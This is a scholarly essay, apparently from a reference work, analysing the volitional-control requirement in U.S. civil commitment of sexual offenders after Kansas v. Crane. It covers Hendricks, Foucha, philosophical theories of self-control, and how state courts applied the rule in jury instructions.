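Scalia, joined by Thomas, thought the majority had misread *Hendricks*. The sentence containing "difficult, if not impossible" cited the statutory definition of mental abnormality, which did not mention inability to control oneself. He concluded that the sentence must have meant that the abnormality already establishes the difficulty. He also pointed out that the Supreme Court had reinstated the commitment in *Hendricks* even though the jury had made no separate finding about control.

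This is a persuasive account of what the Court did in 1997. *How Little Control?* adds that even strong critics of *Hendricks*, among them the law professor Stephen Morse, had not found a separate control requirement in it. Thomas, who wrote the *Hendricks* opinion, joined Scalia's dissent in *Crane*.

But the 1997 opinion also relied on Hendricks's "admitted lack of volitional control, coupled with a prediction of future dangerousness" to distinguish him from other dangerous people. If the abnormality had been enough, his admission would have added nothing. Three of the five justices in the *Hendricks* majority, William Rehnquist, Sandra Day O'Connor and Kennedy, sided with Breyer in *Crane*. The fairest conclusion is that *Hendricks* had not settled whether the state must prove impaired control when a man does not admit it, and that Breyer presented a new rule as an old one.

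Scalia's second objection was that no judge could explain the new test to a jury. He imagined a judge telling jurors to commit Crane only if he was "42% unable" to control himself, or unable to do so three times out of ten, or "appreciably" or "substantially" unable.

The percentage is absurd because self-control has no unit of measurement. The ratio fails because it counts how often a man gives in, which doesn't show how hard he finds it to resist. A man who calmly offends at every safe opportunity may give in ten times out of ten and have no difficulty with control, while another may struggle against a daily urge and lose once a year. An evaluator could at least measure how often an AI system breaks a limit by running it through the same situation many times, which nobody can do with a man.

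The adverb is easier to defend. Juries apply words of degree all the time, and Scalia had no quarrel with asking them whether a man was "likely" to offend again, which also sets no numerical threshold. The Model Penal Code, an influential draft of American criminal law, asks whether a defendant lacked "substantial capacity" to conform his conduct to the law. *How Little Control?* objects that criminal courts tried a volitional test for insanity and abandoned it as impossible to apply. That overstates the history, because some states still use one, though many did give it up. Vagueness is a real drawback of *Crane*, and lower courts disagreed about how far judges must explain the standard to jurors. Colb had the opposite worry from Scalia's, because she expected jurors to find a lack of control readily and honestly.

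In his third objection, Scalia imagined a man with "a will of steel" who has the delusion that every woman he meets is inviting crude sexual advances. This man can control his conduct, but he is obviously dangerous, so Scalia saw no reason for the Constitution to make his commitment depend on an impaired will.

Colb thought the point reasonable, and noted that the insanity defense also usually depends on failures of understanding. The example shows that impaired will cannot be the only condition that ever justifies confinement, but it does not show that the state can do without a further condition, because the man's delusion is one. The delusion clearly distinguishes him from ordinary rapists, and a state could try to commit him under its general law for mentally ill people.

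The Kansas statute that Scalia was defending also might not cover this man. Its definition of mental abnormality leaves out cognition, so he might qualify only if his delusion disturbed his emotions or counted as part of a personality disorder.

### An irresistible impulse and an impulse not resisted

None of the opinions defines control. One case that shows what the possible definitions imply is a man who is sexually attracted to children and molests them only when no police officer is near. Lawyers have long used a version of this example, called the policeman at the elbow, to test claims of irresistible impulse. The argument is that if he would have held back with an officer beside him, he was able to hold back.

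Under a test of total inability, a man who stops himself because an officer is present would not qualify, since he can resist his impulse. But *Crane* requires only serious difficulty, and a man can have serious difficulty resisting an impulse even if he manages it under extreme pressure. Similarly, someone with a badly injured leg may run out of a burning building and still have difficulty walking.

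The American Psychiatric Association doubted that its members could say much more than this. In its *Statement on the Insanity Defense*, published in 1983 after a jury acquitted John Hinckley of shooting President Ronald Reagan, the association wrote that the line between an irresistible impulse and one not resisted "is probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk". It reported that many psychiatrists thought testimony about a defendant's understanding had a stronger scientific basis than testimony about his control, and it favored an insanity test based on whether he could appreciate that his conduct was wrong.

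On that approach, a psychiatrist can say with some confidence that the man in the example knows that molesting children is wrong and illegal, since he hides it from the police. She can say much less about whether he could have stopped himself with nobody watching. *How Little Control?* quotes a commentator who said there was "no objective basis" for separating offenders who were undeterrable from those who were "merely undeterred".

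The twilight comparison does not prove as much as critics of *Crane* need it to. A blurred boundary can still have clear cases on either side, and "serious" difficulty requires a clear case. The harder problem is that psychiatrists may have no good way to tell where a particular man falls on the scale. Breyer quoted the statement for a narrower point, that defective understanding and poor ability to control behavior overlap considerably in psychotic people. That point helps with the man with a will of steel but not with Crane, who was not psychotic. The association also said that the law should hold people with antisocial personality disorder, one of Crane's two diagnoses, accountable for what they do.

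### Strong desire and lack of control

A person can give in to a desire without losing control, though people often treat the strength of a desire as a measure of how little control a person has over it. The philosopher J. L. Austin made fun of this in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), writing that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." In his example, he is tempted to take two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, and he does so without snatching them or wolfing them down.

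Gary Watson's *Skepticism about Weakness of Will* (1977) distinguishes weakness from compulsion, though both involve acting against one's better judgment. A weak person gives in to a desire he would have resisted if he had developed and used a normal degree of self-control. A compulsive desire is too strong to resist even with that degree of self-control.

Under Watson's test, the man who avoids the police is weak if a person with ordinary self-control, given the same attraction to children and the same opportunity, would have held back. Such weakness is common among people who repeatedly commit crimes. The test fits the comparison in *Crane* fairly well, because it measures him against other people instead of against an imaginary standard of total inability. But it is hard to apply in practice. Some people with pedophilia never offend, which suggests that the attraction can be resisted,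 but it is hard to know whether their urges are as strong as his.

The comparison also leaves a group between the weak and the compulsive. A brain injury might leave a man with ordinary desires but far less than ordinary self-control, through no fault of his own. He is not compulsive in Watson's sense, since a normal person would have resisted, but calling him weak seems unfair. He still meets *Crane*'s loss-of-control requirement, because the injury causes him serious difficulty in controlling his behavior.

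### Failure of will and failure of reason

*Uncontrollable Urges and Irrational People* (2002), Stephen Morse's response to *Crane*, argues that the Court never explained what a lack of control was. A man who molests a child acts intentionally, to satisfy a desire. His urge does not move his arms and legs as a seizure would. Morse believes that when people say such a man cannot control himself, the claim is usually best understood to mean that he cannot reason properly about what he is doing. He would have courts ask about the capacity for rationality instead of control.

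On Morse's account, the man who avoids the police seems responsible for his crime. He notices the officer, understands what an arrest would mean, and waits. Morse's test would count him as impaired only if his reasoning failed once the officer had gone, for instance if the urge so filled his mind that he no longer saw the harm to the child as a reason to stop.

Morse's test relies on a judgment of rationality that courts already make in many other settings, and it easily handles Scalia's deluded man, whose reasoning plainly fails. But it has trouble with people who seem to understand all the reasons correctly and still act against them. Hendricks described his condition lucidly and hoped not to offend again. If he was rational, Morse's test would probably have released him, even though the Court used his commitment as its model. To count him as irrational, a court would have to define "irrational"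 as something like "unable to act on good reasons", which would make the test depend on control again.

### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza divide that ability into two parts. Receptivity is the capacity to recognize reasons for acting, and reactivity is the capacity to act on those reasons. They think a person must recognize reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern to be morally responsible, but that his reactivity can be much weaker. It is enough that he would act differently for at least one good reason, with his mind working in the same way.

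By this standard, the man who avoids the police has more than enough control to deserve blame, because he recognizes an officer's presence as a reason to stop and he stops.

Alfred Mele objected with the case of an agoraphobic who is so afraid of leaving his house that he stays in even when his daughter is getting married next door. He would go outside if the house were on fire. So he reacts to one good reason, but it seems wrong to say that he controls whether he goes to the wedding. If that is right, reacting to a single extreme reason is weak evidence of control. The objection is useful for applying *Crane* because it suggests measuring difficulty in controlling behavior by how many kinds of reason will move the person and how strong each has to be.

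Two men who both offend only when no police officer is near can differ in how well they control their behavior. One would also stop for a camera, a passer-by or a good chance that his wife would find out. He offends when he thinks he will get away with it, and his behavior changes with the odds. He is the typical recidivist. The other has asked for treatment, moved away from a school and told his brother never to leave him alone with his nephews. He still offends when he is alone with a child, even when he expects to be caught, and stops only if someone is there ready to arrest him. He recognizes the same reasons as the first man but fails to act on many more of them.

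The second man's precautions show that he has some control over whether he ends up alone with children, even if he has little once he is there. *Crane* does not address whether a man has serious difficulty controlling his behavior if he could reliably avoid that situation but does not always bother. Breyer's phrase does not specify the point at which control should be judged. If control includes such planning, fewer people lack it, and an evaluator has to look at how a man arranges his life as well as at what he does when tempted.

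Michael Crane's conduct was close to the example. One expert pointed to his "impulsivity or failure to plan ahead", but he waited until he was the only customer before he attacked the clerk, so the presence of other people evidently mattered to him. He then stopped in the middle of the attack and ran. He therefore had some control. How much depends on what made him stop, a question the jury that committed him did not have to consider.

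## Why dangerousness alone is not enough

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a man about to leave prison has ordinary self-control and will probably rape again. Under *Crane* he is a typical recidivist, so the state may not commit him. The justices never gave the full argument for this result in one place, but their opinions support one like the following.

1. A person who can govern his own conduct has a right to stay free until he commits a crime, and to go free again once he has served his sentence.
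2. The state deals with such people through the criminal law. It threatens them with punishment beforehand, and blames and punishes them if they offend anyway.
3. Confining them for predicted crimes would turn commitment into a "mechanism for retribution or general deterrence", and those are jobs for the criminal law.
4. Threats and blame do not adequately reach some dangerous people, because a disorder seriously impairs their control.
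5. The state may therefore commit a dangerous person only if it proves a condition that puts him in this group.

### Terry Foucha

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992) is the main authority against confining people for dangerousness alone. Terry Foucha entered a couple's home with a revolver, intending to steal. In 1984 a Louisiana court found him not guilty by reason of insanity and sent him to a state psychiatric facility. Four years later the superintendent recommended his release, and a panel reported no evidence of mental illness since his admission.

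A doctor who examined Foucha thought that drugs had probably caused a temporary psychosis and that he had recovered. Foucha had an antisocial personality, which the doctor considered untreatable but not a mental disease, and he had got into several altercations at the facility. Asked whether Foucha would be dangerous, the doctor said only that he would not "feel comfortable in certifying" that Foucha would not be. Louisiana required Foucha to prove that he was safe, so this answer was enough to keep him in the facility.

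The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. Justice Byron White wrote that holding Foucha on these grounds was "only a step away from substituting confinements for dangerousness for our present system", in which the state, with narrow exceptions, imprisons only people it has proved guilty of a crime. If Foucha had assaulted other inmates, Louisiana could have charged him with assault and sought a longer sentence for a repeat offender. In a part of the opinion that won only four votes, White added that Louisiana released ordinary prisoners when their terms ended, even though many probably had the same personality disorder.

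*Foucha* is firm authority against indefinite confinement for danger alone, but weaker authority against detention that is short and closely limited. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Court had already let federal judges jail some defendants before trial because they were dangerous, with no mental condition required. White distinguished that law because it covered only serious charges, made the government prove the danger at a full hearing and strictly limited the length of detention. Justice O'Connor, who supplied the fifth vote, thought a state might be able to keep holding a sane person after an insanity acquittal if the nature and length of the detention fitted a pressing public danger. Her reason was that a court had already found that he committed the criminal act.

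### Kennedy's warning

The phrase in the third premise comes from Justice Kennedy, although he dissented in *Foucha*. He wrote in his *Hendricks* concurrence that the Court's precedents would not support civil confinement that became a "mechanism for retribution or general deterrence". The Court adopted the phrase in *Crane* to explain why it required a distinction between the two kinds of offender.

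Taken literally, Kennedy's warning does not address the usual worry about preventive confinement. A state that locks up a man for what he may do next is trying to keep him away from victims, not to exact retribution or deter others. The warning applies better when officials use commitment to make up for a sentence they think was too short. Crane's case came close to this, since the store clerk accepted his plea to a single count after prosecutors told her that the predator law could keep him confined. Hendricks also had a plea bargain that spared him a much longer term, but his prosecutor could not have planned on using the Act, which passed ten years later.

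White's reasoning in *Foucha* covers the more common case, in which the state's only aim is to protect people. Confining a responsible man for a predicted crime still lets the state skip the charge, the proof of guilt and the fixed sentence. The third premise is stronger if it rests on the loss of these safeguards as well as on Kennedy's phrase.

### Half the men in prison

In *Crane*, Justice Breyer wrote that 40 to 60 percent of male prisoners could be diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder, a figure from Moran's 1999 article on how common the disorder is. A high rate is not surprising, because a criminal record is good evidence for the diagnosis.

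Suppose evaluators expect 100 sexual offenders who are about to leave prison to offend again. If the disorder is as common among them as among male prisoners generally, a clinician could diagnose 40 to 60 of them. A state that had to prove only danger and this diagnosis could confine about half of the 100. It could not claim that these men differed from typical recidivists, since about half of ordinary prisoners would meet the same diagnostic criteria. The share among the 100 might well be higher, because a long history of offending both raises the predicted danger and counts toward the diagnosis.

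Even if half the men in Kansas's prisons have the disorder, the state could not commit them all. The Act also requires a sexually violent offense and a likelihood of more, so it does not reach a burglar with the disorder. The argument does not depend on the exact percentage. If only a quarter of prisoners had the disorder, it would still be a poor way to pick out people who do not belong in the criminal courts.

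Kansas created this difficulty through the Act's original preamble, which, as the U.S. Supreme Court recorded in *Hendricks*, described sexually violent predators as generally having "anti-social personality features" that did not respond to existing treatment for mental illness. The doctor in Louisiana had described Foucha in much the same way, and Louisiana lost that case. To survive *Foucha*, the Kansas law had to require something that Foucha himself did not have, which in *Crane* was serious difficulty in controlling behavior.

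### Responsible at trial, impaired at release

In 1984 a Kansas court sentenced Hendricks as a man responsible for his crimes. Ten years later the state asked a jury to confine him, relying on his own statement that he could not control the urge to abuse children. He also admitted that he had abused children whenever he was not confined, so the problem almost certainly began before he went to prison. Critics say that the state cannot consistently punish him as responsible for his acts and then confine him as unable to control them.

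The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different degrees of control. Someone can have enough control to deserve punishment but too little for the threat of punishment to stop him reliably. Similarly, a driver who knows his eyesight is failing is to blame if he drives anyway and hits someone, and the state can also take away his license because he cannot see well.

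But the arrangement is still unfair to Hendricks, who lost far more than a license. His impaired control did not excuse him from punishment, but it then became the main reason to keep him confined. Corrado, a law professor at the University of North Carolina, quotes a brief in which the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the Act's real purpose was to extend the confinement of dangerous people who were not mentally ill and had finished their sentences.

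How Kansas handled Hendricks during his sentence gives this charge some support. In his dissent in *Hendricks*, Breyer pointed out that Kansas conceded that Hendricks's condition was treatable, yet offered him no treatment until after his release date and only inadequate treatment after that. A state that believed a prisoner could not control himself, and wanted to help him, would have started treatment sooner. Breyer concluded that Kansas was trying to punish Hendricks further. The majority replied that a commitment law can be civil even if treatment is a secondary aim.

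European judges have taken a view closer to Breyer's. Germany has long used a "double track", which *Comment on Slobogin* describes as a fixed prison sentence followed by indefinite preventive detention. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights decided that the preventive period counted as punishment, so the safeguards on punishment applied to it. If the U.S. Supreme Court had reasoned the same way, Hendricks would probably have won his claim of retroactive punishment, because he committed his crimes before Kansas passed the Act.

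Another way to remove the inconsistency is to make the state choose between punishment and commitment. Slobogin's *Prevention as the Primary Goal of Sentencing* (2011) describes scholars, including Stephen Morse and Eric Janus, who would generally allow long-term preventive detention only for people who lack autonomy. Janus, borrowing an earlier court's phrase, read *Hendricks* as limiting commitment to people who are "too sick to deserve punishment". Under that rule, Kansas could have imprisoned Hendricks or committed him, but not one after the other for the same impairment. The rule is fairer than the Court's, but it would free some people whom punishment has failed to stop.

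### Does impaired control mean that threats fail?

The fourth premise assumes that threats do not adequately deter a person with seriously impaired control. The justices on both sides in *Crane* seem to have accepted something like this. The *Hendricks* majority thought the threat of confinement was unlikely to deter people with a mental abnormality, and Justice Scalia wrote in his *Crane* dissent that ordinary recidivists, by contrast, "choose to reoffend".

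Poor self-control and being undeterred by prison often go together, but each can occur without the other. A man with poor control may fight a strong urge every day and still hold back because he dreads going to prison again. Another man, in firm control of what he does, may have decided to shoot his former business partner and wait beside the body for the police. No prison sentence will deter him, but *Crane* does not allow the state to commit him, since he has no disorder.

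The word "adequately" is also ambiguous. In one sense, threats failed with everyone in prison, including the burglar who thought the house had no alarm. If the fourth premise uses that sense, it covers every typical recidivist. It has to mean that the person would offend even if he faced a much more serious or more certain threat. His past crimes are weak evidence of that, because he may have expected to get away with all of them. *How Little Control?* made a similar complaint about the difficulty of distinguishing people who cannot be deterred from people who simply were not.

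A defender of *Crane* could reply that the premise concerns blame as well as threats. The man who shoots his partner is fully to blame, so a criminal court can give him what he deserves even though it could not deter him. Someone with seriously impaired control is harder to deter and, on most views, somewhat less to blame. This is a better reason than deterrence alone for treating the two men differently. But it fits badly with what Kansas did to Hendricks, because the state held him to blame for his crimes before it committed him.

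### The equally dangerous man who goes free

Two rapists nearing the end of their sentences might each have a 60 percent chance of raping someone within five years. One has a disorder that seriously impairs his self-control. The other chooses to attack when he thinks he won't be caught. Under *Crane*, the state may be able to commit the first but must release the second, although he is just as dangerous.

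The usual defense is that the second man can still decide not to offend. Confining him now treats a choice he has not made as if he had already made it. He can also avoid punishment by obeying the law, but he can do nothing to avoid confinement based on a prediction from his age and record.

The problem with this defense is that the prediction already accounts for his capacity for choice. The estimate is 60 percent even though he lives under the criminal law like everyone else. Calling him deterrable means only that a stronger threat would work, which will not help a victim unless somebody makes the threat stronger.

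The state can often protect the public from a dangerous man without confining him indefinitely. It can supervise him closely after release, make him wear a location monitor and warn him that a new offense will bring a very long sentence. These measures should work better on a man who weighs the odds than on one who offends even when he expects to be caught, and they restrict him much less than indefinite confinement. A legislature can also set long sentences for repeat offenders in advance, as White noted in *Foucha*, so a dangerous man need not be released after a few years.

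Even so, some men like the calculating man will rape again, and commitment would have prevented it. Anyone who accepts the first premise has to accept those crimes in order to protect the 40 percent who would not have offended and everyone else whom officials might one day call dangerous. That is a moral judgment, and people who put more weight on the victims can reasonably reject it. *Salerno* suggests that the Court itself does not treat the premise as absolute, at least for detention lasting a few months before a trial.

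### Slobogin's undeterrability standard

Christopher Slobogin thinks the Court never gave a clear rationale for the control requirement, and he would replace it with a direct test of deterrability. He argues that the state should use a separate system of preventive detention only for people whom a serious prospect of criminal punishment is unlikely to affect. *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* (2003) defines such a person as someone who characteristically does not know that his criminal activity is criminal, or who has "a characteristic willingness to commit crime despite certain and significant punishment".

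The definition handles several awkward cases well. Scalia's man with a will of steel, who believes that every woman is inviting his advances, qualifies despite his strong will because he does not realize that he is committing a crime. The calculating rapist does not qualify, because he would stop if he were sure of arrest. The man who means to shoot his partner is a closer call, since he may be willing to go to prison only over this one grudge, and such willingness would hardly be characteristic of him.

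In other ways the standard reaches further than *Crane*. Slobogin lists four groups who might meet it: people with serious mental illness, people with severe problems of impulse control, enemy combatants and some terrorists, and people who endanger others merely by being at large, such as carriers of a contagious disease. Many in the last two groups have no disorder and make their own decisions. Slobogin considers this an advantage of his standard, because the law has always allowed the detention of combatants and contagious people, and a theory based on lack of autonomy cannot explain why. He also argues that lack of autonomy only weakens a person's claim to be free, while undeterrability shows why the state needs something besides the criminal law.

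The limits of the second group are the weak point. Slobogin suggests that it might include people at the extreme end of psychopathy who have complete disregard for the law, which could bring back the problem of the prison population. To prevent this, he requires undeterrability to be significant and cites Minnesota's requirement of "an utter lack of power" to control sexual impulses. But that is close to the absolute test that the Court rejected in *Crane*. Evidence would also be scarce, because punishment is almost never certain and few offenders have shown what they would do if it were. Hendricks went back to abusing children after every prison term, but he may have hoped each time that nobody would find out.

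Slobogin would still let the state confine dangerous, deterrable offenders, but through criminal sentences. Experts in reducing reoffending would decide when a convicted person leaves prison, within broad limits set by the legislature and with regular reviews of the risk. Commitment after the sentence would then be pointless. In 2011 he wanted what an offender deserves to constrain these sentences only very loosely, but Slobogin (2021) proposes ranges consistent with desert. His approach keeps part of the first premise, because the state must convict responsible people before confining them, but it gives up the idea that a man's punishment is complete once he has served a fixed term.

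### Ferzan and people who have begun

Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, rejects the assumption that the state can deal with dangerous people only by punishing responsible people for their crimes or committing the mentally ill, and has no power to restrain a responsible person substantially before he commits a crime. She thinks that legislatures have tried to fill this gap by criminalizing early preparation that deserves little or no punishment, and that the Supreme Court has failed to draw a principled line between the ordinary criminal and the mentally ill.

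Ferzan bases her alternative on self-defense. If a man attacks you, his culpable conduct gives you the right to use force against him, and you don't have to show that he is ill. In the same way, she argues, a dangerous person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state the right to stop him. The additional factor is then his conduct rather than a condition he has.

On Ferzan's approach, the state might restrain a man who has picked out a victim, learned when she is alone and bought rope, if the law treats these steps as enough. It could not restrain the calculating rapist at the end of his sentence merely because evaluators predict a new attack, since he has not started on one. Nor could it hold Hendricks on this ground, because he had been in prison for almost ten years. Kansas therefore could not use this approach to confine the people it most wanted to hold. But the approach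 is more respectful of responsible people than confinement based on prediction, because they can avoid restraint by not taking the first step.

It is less clear how far the comparison with self-defense extends. A person defending himself normally faces an imminent attack, while a planned rape may be weeks away, and the planner may still change his mind. Yaffe (2011) argues in *Prevention and Imminence* that the justification for harming someone to prevent a wrong is often much weaker when the wrong is not imminent. If so, Ferzan's theory is strongest close to the crime, when the police can often arrest the man for an attempt, and weakest in the early stages, where the gap is widest.

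### The older rule

Arulanantham's *Rethinking Preventive Detention*, forthcoming in the UCLA Law Review, argues that American law once had a simpler rule. Before World War II, on his account, the state could not detain a person to prevent conduct that it could punish as a crime, and had to use the criminal law, with all its protections, instead. The rule began to erode when the government incarcerated Japanese Americans during the war, and it disappeared as the Supreme Court approved the detention of noncitizen members of the Communist Party and later of defendants awaiting trial. Courts now balance public safety against individual liberty, a method he thinks can justify almost any scheme of detention.

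This rule would be much stricter than *Crane*. Under it, Hendricks's impaired control would not have made his commitment lawful, because Kansas could punish him for child molestation. The rule could still allow the commitment of a person whom the law excuses as insane, because the state cannot punish him and detaining him does not sidestep a criminal trial. It would also avoid the charge of inconsistency, because it would rule out commitment for anyone whom the state could hold responsible.

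Historians and lawyers may not accept Arulanantham's account. Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, call it "something of an article of faith" that preventive detention conflicts with American law and values, but they argue that the practice has been common. Their evidence does not necessarily refute Arulanantham, because detention could have been common without substituting for prosecution. For example, confining a man with smallpox does not replace a criminal charge.

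*Pearson* is a more direct difficulty. In 1940, two years before the incarceration of Japanese Americans began, the Supreme Court upheld a Minnesota statute for committing people whose sexual misconduct the state could often have prosecuted. Because the statute as narrowed required an utter lack of control, the justices may have seen these people as closer to the insane than to ordinary criminals. If so, the law already had an exception for impaired control before the changes Arulanantham describes, though a narrower one than in *Crane*.

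## How courts decide whether control is seriously impaired

*Crane* requires proof of serious difficulty in controlling behavior, but the justices did not say who must find it or what evidence is enough. Juries in several states had already committed men under instructions that did not mention control, like those at Crane's trial. Courts in those states then had to decide whether to uphold the verdicts.

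### Whether jurors must be told about control

Robert Williams raped two women in California in 1981 and a third in 1987, while he was on parole. In September 2001 a jury found him to be a sexually violent predator under a statute that copies the Kansas definition of mental abnormality almost word for word. The judge had refused his lawyer's request to tell jurors that the disorder must make him unable to control his dangerous behavior. The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Crane* four months later, while his appeal was pending.

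The Supreme Court of California's *People v. Williams (Robert)* (2003) upheld the commitment and required no new instruction. The reasoning has five steps.

1. The statute requires a mental disorder that affects a person's emotional or volitional capacity.
2. The disorder must predispose him to sexual crimes strongly enough to make him a menace to others.
3. It must also make him likely to commit more of them.
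4. A person in that condition has serious difficulty controlling his behavior.
5. Jurors who find the first three things have therefore found serious difficulty too, even if nobody used the words.

The fourth step is doubtful because a man whose disorder only leaves him without pity or remorse could meet the first three conditions and still be able to control himself. Justice Joyce Kennard wrote in her concurrence that the statute, read literally, covers people who can refrain from predatory acts "but choose to commit them anyway", and that *Crane* does not allow the state to civilly commit such people. The majority answered a similar objection in a footnote, saying that the word "menace" conveys how serious the impairment must be. But "menace" describes how dangerous a man is, not how hard he finds it to stop.

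A higher probability of reoffending does not prove impaired control either, because a man who offends at every safe opportunity is very likely to offend again and may have no difficulty controlling himself. California courts read "likely" as a serious and well-founded risk, which can be less than even. Both experts in Williams's case used a statistical scale that put the risk for his score at 39 percent within five years. Wisconsin jurors must find that the disorder makes new sexual violence "much more likely than not". The Wisconsin Supreme Court nonetheless held in *State v. John Lee Laxton* (2002) that this finding "necessarily and implicitly" includes serious difficulty with control, and it upheld Laxton's commitment.

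The causal wording gives these courts better support. The Arizona Supreme Court reasoned that the state proves serious difficulty when it proves that the disorder, rather than a voluntary decision, makes the person act as he does. If jurors understand "makes" in that strong sense, the fourth step is true almost by definition. But in ordinary speech people use the word more loosely, as when they say that ambition makes someone likely to work late, even though that person still chooses to do it.

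In her *Laxton* dissent, Chief Justice Shirley Abrahamson accepted that judges could read a control requirement into the statute to keep it constitutional. But she thought jurors, who are not lawyers, would understand a disorder that "predisposes" someone to violence as a tendency or a susceptibility, "not an interference with free will". Justice Kennard agreed with the majority's reading of California's statute but had the same worry about jurors, who "will know nothing of the majority's sophisticated exercise in statutory construction".

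### What the Supreme Court's orders imply

Courts that found the requirement already in the statute also relied on what the U.S. Supreme Court had done. In *Hendricks* it upheld the Kansas Act as written, and in *Crane* it did not order anyone to change a jury instruction. Sixteen states had such laws at the time and held more than 1,200 people under them. The South Carolina Supreme Court reasoned that if all of these people needed new hearings, the U.S. Supreme Court would surely have said so, and the Supreme Court of California adopted this argument.

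The Missouri Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Eddie J. Thomas* (2002) drew the opposite conclusion from the same two cases. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Kansas court in *Hendricks*, which left the commitment standing, but in *Crane* it vacated the Kansas judgment and sent the case back for more proceedings. The Missouri judges thought this difference showed that Kansas still had to address the question of control. This is a good inference, because if a verdict in the words of the statute had been enough, the U.S. Supreme Court could have restored Crane's commitment too.

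Eddie Thomas had served 17 years of a 23-year sentence for raping and sodomizing children when Missouri petitioned to commit him, one day before his parole. The court ordered new trials for him and another man, Desi Edwards, because nobody had asked the jurors whether either man had serious difficulty controlling his behavior, and the issue was open to dispute. It thought the evidence could support that finding in both cases. Missouri judges had previously told jurors that the abnormality must predispose the person to sexual violence to a degree that made him a menace. After the ruling, they had to tell jurors that it must do so "in a degree that causes the individual serious difficulty in controlling his behavior".

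Chief Justice Limbaugh argued in dissent that the new words were unnecessary if the old instruction already required serious difficulty. If it did not, he argued, the statute lacked an element that the Constitution demands, and the court should have struck it down instead of rewriting it. The majority called its wording a refinement of a term already in the statute. Courts often save a broad law by reading it narrowly, as Minnesota's did with the law in *Pearson*. Limbaugh's argument therefore leaves out a third possibility, that the statute is ambiguous and the instruction specifies which meaning jurors should use.

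### Washington's middle course

The Washington Supreme Court reviewed six men's commitments in *In re the Det. of Thorell* (2003). The majority held that jurors need not make a separate finding about control. It also held that the state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the person has serious difficulty controlling his behavior, and that appellate judges must check the record for that proof. Besides a diagnosis, the state needed a history of sexual violence and expert testimony linking the two to a serious lack of control.

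Chief Justice Gerry Alexander objected that searching the record cannot replace a verdict. On appeal, judges view the evidence in the light most favorable to the state and ask whether a rational juror could have found serious difficulty controlling behavior, not whether any juror actually did. In a case like Crane's, where the experts were unsure how much control he had, those questions can easily have different answers. Alexander also complained that the majority had followed Justice Scalia's dissent in *Crane* instead of the Court's majority opinion.

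He also pointed out that the U.S. Supreme Court had since vacated *Varner*, an Illinois decision that found the control requirement within the definition of mental disorder, much as Washington now did. This is limited evidence for his view, because such an order tells a court to reconsider in light of a new case, and the court may reach the same result for better reasons.

Alexander and the Missouri court have the stronger argument. The appeal judges agree that the state must prove serious difficulty, and jurors decide whether it has, so they should be told about the requirement. This takes one sentence. It may not change many verdicts, especially if jurors readily infer a lack of control from repeated offending, as Colb expected. But a juror who thinks that a man is dangerous and chose his crimes would at least know that the law requires a vote against commitment.

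Many judges who saw no constitutional need for the instruction recommended it anyway. The Washington majority called it "the better practice", the Arizona court ordered its trial judges to give one in future cases, and Kennard urged California to do the same. Within weeks of *Crane*, Wisconsin's standard instructions for these trials changed to require a disorder that "causes serious difficulty in controlling behavior" and to warn jurors that not everyone with a mental disorder has such difficulty. Iowa, like Missouri, made the wording compulsory. The dispute doesn't arise under the federal statute for sexual offenders, because its definition already includes serious difficulty.

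### Quillen and release in Kansas

In 2011, the Kansas Supreme Court made serious difficulty in controlling behavior part of the test for an initial commitment, and in 2018 the legislature added it to the definition of a sexually violent predator. But the part of the Act that governs release, which applied to Richard Quillen's case, still did not mention control.

Quillen had several convictions for sexual crimes against children, and in 2006 he agreed to a court order declaring him a sexually violent predator. He later applied for transitional release, the first step out of secure confinement. Before his trial in 2018 he had a stroke that partly paralyzed his right side and made it hard for him to speak. The state's witnesses diagnosed pedophilia and a personality disorder and described poor impulse control. His therapist had seen him get angry with people and yell or walk away. Quillen's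 expert, Robert Barnett, said Quillen had a history of controlling himself in the program and was no more likely to offend than a member of the public.

The judge told the jury that the state had to prove that Quillen's abnormality or disorder still made him unsafe to release, and that he was likely to commit more sexual violence if released. Quillen asked the judge to add a sentence about serious difficulty in controlling his behavior, but the judge refused. Quillen lost, but the Kansas Court of Appeals ordered a new trial.

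The Kansas Supreme Court ruled partly for each side in *In the Matter of the Care and Treatment of Richard A. Quillen* (2021). It rejected the state's argument that it could keep Quillen confined without showing a lack of control. The court relied on *O'Connor v. Donaldson*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that a commitment cannot continue once its basis no longer exists. If serious difficulty controlling his behavior was part of what justified confining Quillen, the state had to prove that he still had that difficulty. That is plainly right, since otherwise Kansas could hold a man who had regained ordinary control and was no different from a typical recidivist.

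But the court then reinstated the verdict. It joined what it described as the majority of states and held that instructions are adequate if, as a whole, they require jurors to find serious difficulty "necessarily and implicitly". This is harder to accept here than in Wisconsin or California, because the two instructions Quillen challenged were in effect about danger, namely whether he was safe and whether he was likely to offend. A juror who believed Barnett about Quillen's self-control could still have voted to keep him committed because of his record and his diagnosis.

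### Conduct against a man's own interest

Experts cannot observe a person's control directly, so they infer it from his history, what he says about himself and what he does in custody. The evidence about Williams was unusually strong on all three. During his first rape, in a park, he did not stop when the police arrived, and they had to pull him off the woman.

Williams's conduct in custody also suggests that his control was seriously impaired. Prison staff cited him five times for exposing himself, and one of the state's psychologists, Kent Franks, counted six more incidents in three months at a state hospital. At least one of these took place while he was waiting for the trial that would decide whether he went free, when he had every reason to behave and could expect staff to notice and record what he did. The other psychologist, Dennis Sheppard, reported that Williams had said he felt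 "like a fish on a hook". Williams offered no evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court of California could fairly conclude that an instruction about control would have made no difference in his case, though it might in someone else's.

The evidence about the six men in *Thorell* was more uneven. In Casper Ross's case, for example, a psychologist, Dr. Eusanio, diagnosed three personality disorders and alcohol dependence, and told the jury that they affected Ross's emotional or volitional capacity. Dr. Eusanio then described a man who thinks the law does not apply to him, wants things for himself, and uses whatever resources he has to hide his behavior and manipulate people. The description includes a "strong compulsion", but most of it would fit a successful swindler, and hiding a crime takes planning and restraint.

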